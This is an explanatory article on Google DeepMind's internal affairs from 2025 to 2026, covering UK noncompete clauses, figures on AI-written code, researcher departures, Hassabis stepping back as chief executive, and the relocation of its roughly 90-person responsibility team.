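In April 2025, Business Insider, citing four former DeepMind employees, reported on staff in Britain whose contracts contained noncompetes, which bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. Six months was common, but some senior researchers faced a full year of garden leave, during which they drew their salary but did no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes one of the four asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" It credits the story to Business Insider without naming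 a reporter. Google had gone from the first Gemini models to Gemini 1.5 in only ten weeks, so even six months away could leave a researcher a generation behind.

Other sites made the practice sound more extreme than it was. Heise's headline, *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, presented the longest term, which applied to some senior people, as the rule. Tom's Hardware was more careful in *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*, writing "up to a year". Fortune (2025) gave the fairest short version that June, describing clauses of six to 12 months for some researchers.

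The dispute had become public in March, when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, complained about the contracts on X. (He is not the Daniel De Freitas who built LaMDA.) He wrote that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape, called the practice an abuse of power and told staff not to sign. He had an interest in the matter, since Microsoft was a rival that could have hired these people. He also wrote that some of them asked him for a job because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted. At least a few of them, then, probably wanted an outside offer to show their boss and may not have meant to leave.

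Google told Business Insider that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The wording closely follows British law, under which courts enforce a noncompete only if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than is reasonable. A long noncompete is easier to defend for someone who knows how the next Gemini model works than for a junior engineer, which may be why the lengths varied.

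Noncompete clauses are unenforceable in California, and in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Google could therefore enforce one against a researcher in London but not against a colleague with the same job at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to TechRepublic, some British staff considered moving to California to escape the clauses.

In 2023 the British government proposed a three-month cap on noncompetes, which would have halved DeepMind's common six-month term, but the cap had not become law when the story appeared. The government asked for views on reform again in late 2025. Google doesn't appear to have announced any change to its contracts. A noncompete can only delay a move to a rival, and in 2026 several of DeepMind's best-known London researchers left for Anthropic.

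### Who writes Google's code

In April 2026 Langley reported that AI generated 75% of new code at Google and that engineers reviewed it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn. In February Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, put it at about half, according to Android Authority. She was probably repeating the autumn figure, because otherwise the share would have risen from about 50% to 75% in about two months.

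A share of this kind measures where the text of the code came from. If engineers write 100 lines by hand and AI writes another 100, the AI share is 50%. The share rises to 75% if the engineers keep writing 100 lines and the AI's output grows to 300, which gives Google twice as much code. It also rises to 75% if the total stays at 200 lines and the engineers write only 50 of them. These two cases have very different consequences for how much Google produces and how many engineers it needs.

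The figure also leaves out most of what makes software expensive, including the time spent deciding what to build, checking the AI's work and repairing it a year later. It counts a routine test the same as a difficult algorithm of the same length.

Google's employees also had reasons to use AI whether or not it helped them. Android Authority reported that the company tracked how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool, and made training sessions mandatory. Google also tied AI use to performance reviews, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026). Engineers who know that managers count AI use may let the tool write code that they could have typed faster themselves.

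One part of this push was Project EAT, which Business Insider's *Inside Google's 'Project EAT,' its plan to supercharge staff with AI* described from internal documents. The unit responsible for Google's data centres and chips set it up to help employees adopt AI products and to standardise how they used them. Google confirmed the project. According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Project EAT Aims to Boost Productivity in an AI-Powered Workplace*, a spokesperson said it began in May 2025 and had already produced tools that more employees now used. Project EAT followed Goose and had similar but broader aims.

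People disagreed publicly about whether the tools were any good. In April the programmer Steve Yegge argued on X that Google had fallen far behind in adopting AI, partly because an industry-wide hiring freeze had kept out newcomers who could have pointed this out. A reply on Google's behalf, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, said that over 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. In agentic coding, the AI carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as finding a bug, changing several files and running the tests. The figure is inconsistent with the idea that hardly anyone at Google used such tools, but it doesn't measure how well they worked, since it would include an engineer who tried one once that week and gave up.

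The engineers' own choices are better evidence. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google*, also from April, cited three people who said that some Google DeepMind employees could use Claude, Anthropic's model, for coding, while most of Google could not. When someone proposed settling the resulting quarrel by removing everyone's access, several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave. Bloomberg, citing three former employees, reported that the users included people working on Gemini itself, according to Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*.

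Two months after Langley's article, Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media reported that employees were sharing memes about how bad Google's AI was. It is unclear how many colleagues agreed, as with the jokes about Bard in 2023. Google's reply first included the sentence "it's critical that we maintain humans in the loop". After publication, a spokesperson asked 404 Media to run a slightly different version without that sentence, according to a passage from the article that Willison (2026) quoted. This may have been ordinary editing, but it is odd for a company to withdraw a sentence in its favour, since human review is what makes the 75% figure reassuring.

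### The losses of June 2026

Google's models had fallen behind in coding. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in November 2025, but the lead was brief. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Other companies meanwhile built coding agents, which became the basis for a wave of products for people who don't write code. In May 2026, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the next month, then missed that date and another in mid-July. It acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve in coding and that its teams were working on it.

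In one week that June, Google DeepMind lost two of its most famous researchers. Shazeer, a Transformer author and co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI. Axios noted that Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his Character.AI team back. Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel.

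The Financial Times then reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. A spokesperson told Scientific American, for its article *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, before Jumper's exit. Some members had gone to other projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

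Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures. Rivals offered enormous pay, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet gone public, so researchers who joined before then could hope to get rich from their shares. Others were tired of being behind. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that people burn out when the crunch never ends. Google responded that talent regularly moves between technology companies. It does, but it is unusual for a company to lose a Nobel laureate and the co-lead of its main product within a week.

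In April Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In May a group of London staff launched a bid for union recognition. Google declined to grant it voluntarily and instead offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. The Alphabet Workers Union of 2021 had also grown partly out of anger over military work, but the London campaign was the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI laboratory. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June over the Pentagon deal, after months of lobbying inside the company that included trying to win Dean's support.

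### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean left the same day after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit). In his memo, Pichai named one partner, the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. Axios named two more, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google is investing in the company and will supply its computing. Shazeer had already left, so Gemini had now lost both of its original technical leads and a later one. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

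Google said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wrote to staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to help influence what came next. Albergotti's (2026) scoop, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, supports this version. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti, a Semafor editor, that nobody had pushed him out. Hassabis had been handing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed him in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's AI products.

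A week later Reuters published the best account of the pressure on Gemini, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), based on interviews with seven people who knew about the model's development. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who no longer holds an executive title, had told hundreds of employees in April that DeepMind must move faster. He wanted more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. One source said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. Two others said Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing in areas such as coding. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's role.

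The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Cai also reported, from five sources, that Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of model development for over a year, and two people said that Hassabis had stepped back from managing Gemini soon after its start in 2023. This fits the public record, since Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025 and moved him from London to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Semafor's report of a gradual handover is therefore well supported. Its claim that Hassabis went willingly is harder to check, because sources familiar with an executive's thinking are often friends of that executive.

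Hassabis's interest in science can explain why he stepped down as chief executive, but not why Google abolished the position. Kavukcuoglu does the work of a chief executive without the title, and at a meeting on 6 August he and Hassabis told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from Google DeepMind into the corporate structure. These decisions make sense if Pichai wanted closer control of the unit that builds Gemini. Most likely, Hassabis had wanted to give up day-to-day management for some time, and Gemini's delays made Google keen to let him do so and to take more control of the unit at the same time.

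Google rejected part of this. A spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Three DeepMind engineers disagreed and thought the parent company was absorbing the lab. One of them said Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg". The engineers could see the effects of the changes, but engineers are rarely involved when a chief executive makes such decisions.

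The Verge's *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* added ethical conflict as a cause and described Dean as a source of political opposition within the company. A current employee saw his exit as the end of "the vestiges of Google's idealism". An ethical motive is plausible for Dean, who told The New York Times that his new company might make decisions against its purest financial interests. There is less evidence connecting Hassabis's move to the Pentagon contract.

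Later events support both sides to some extent. In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to discuss what should follow AGI, from safety to sharing the gains of growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). That is the kind of work Hassabis said he wanted to do. Google has also released Gemini 4, which returned it to the small group of companies with the strongest public models. Google was already training Gemini 4 before the leadership changed, so the new management can't take all the credit.

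### The responsibility team's move

In late August Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the internal email announcing the move and employees' posts about it on a staff message board.

Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) noted that the team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such tests check, for example, whether a model would give useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. The team also studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. Its members feared that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Testers who don't know what a new model can do may not know which dangers to test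 for. Some members asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, and managers refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

Google did not dispute the move. It told the Journal that many of its teams worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

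Google had argued the reverse in April 2024, when Pichai moved Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness to the developers improved safety work in 2024, Google should have explained to its staff why distance would improve it in 2026, but the statement to the Journal included no explanation.

An outside division could give the team more freedom, because a team that reports to the head of Gemini may find it hard to tell him that his model isn't ready. But global affairs exists to defend Google's interests before governments and the public, so it has its own reasons to dislike an alarming test result. Google had tried this arrangement before with its Responsible Innovation team, a small group that reviewed AI projects for ethical problems. That team sat in the same division until January 2024, when it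 lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google said then that the work would continue in a stronger form and declined to give details.
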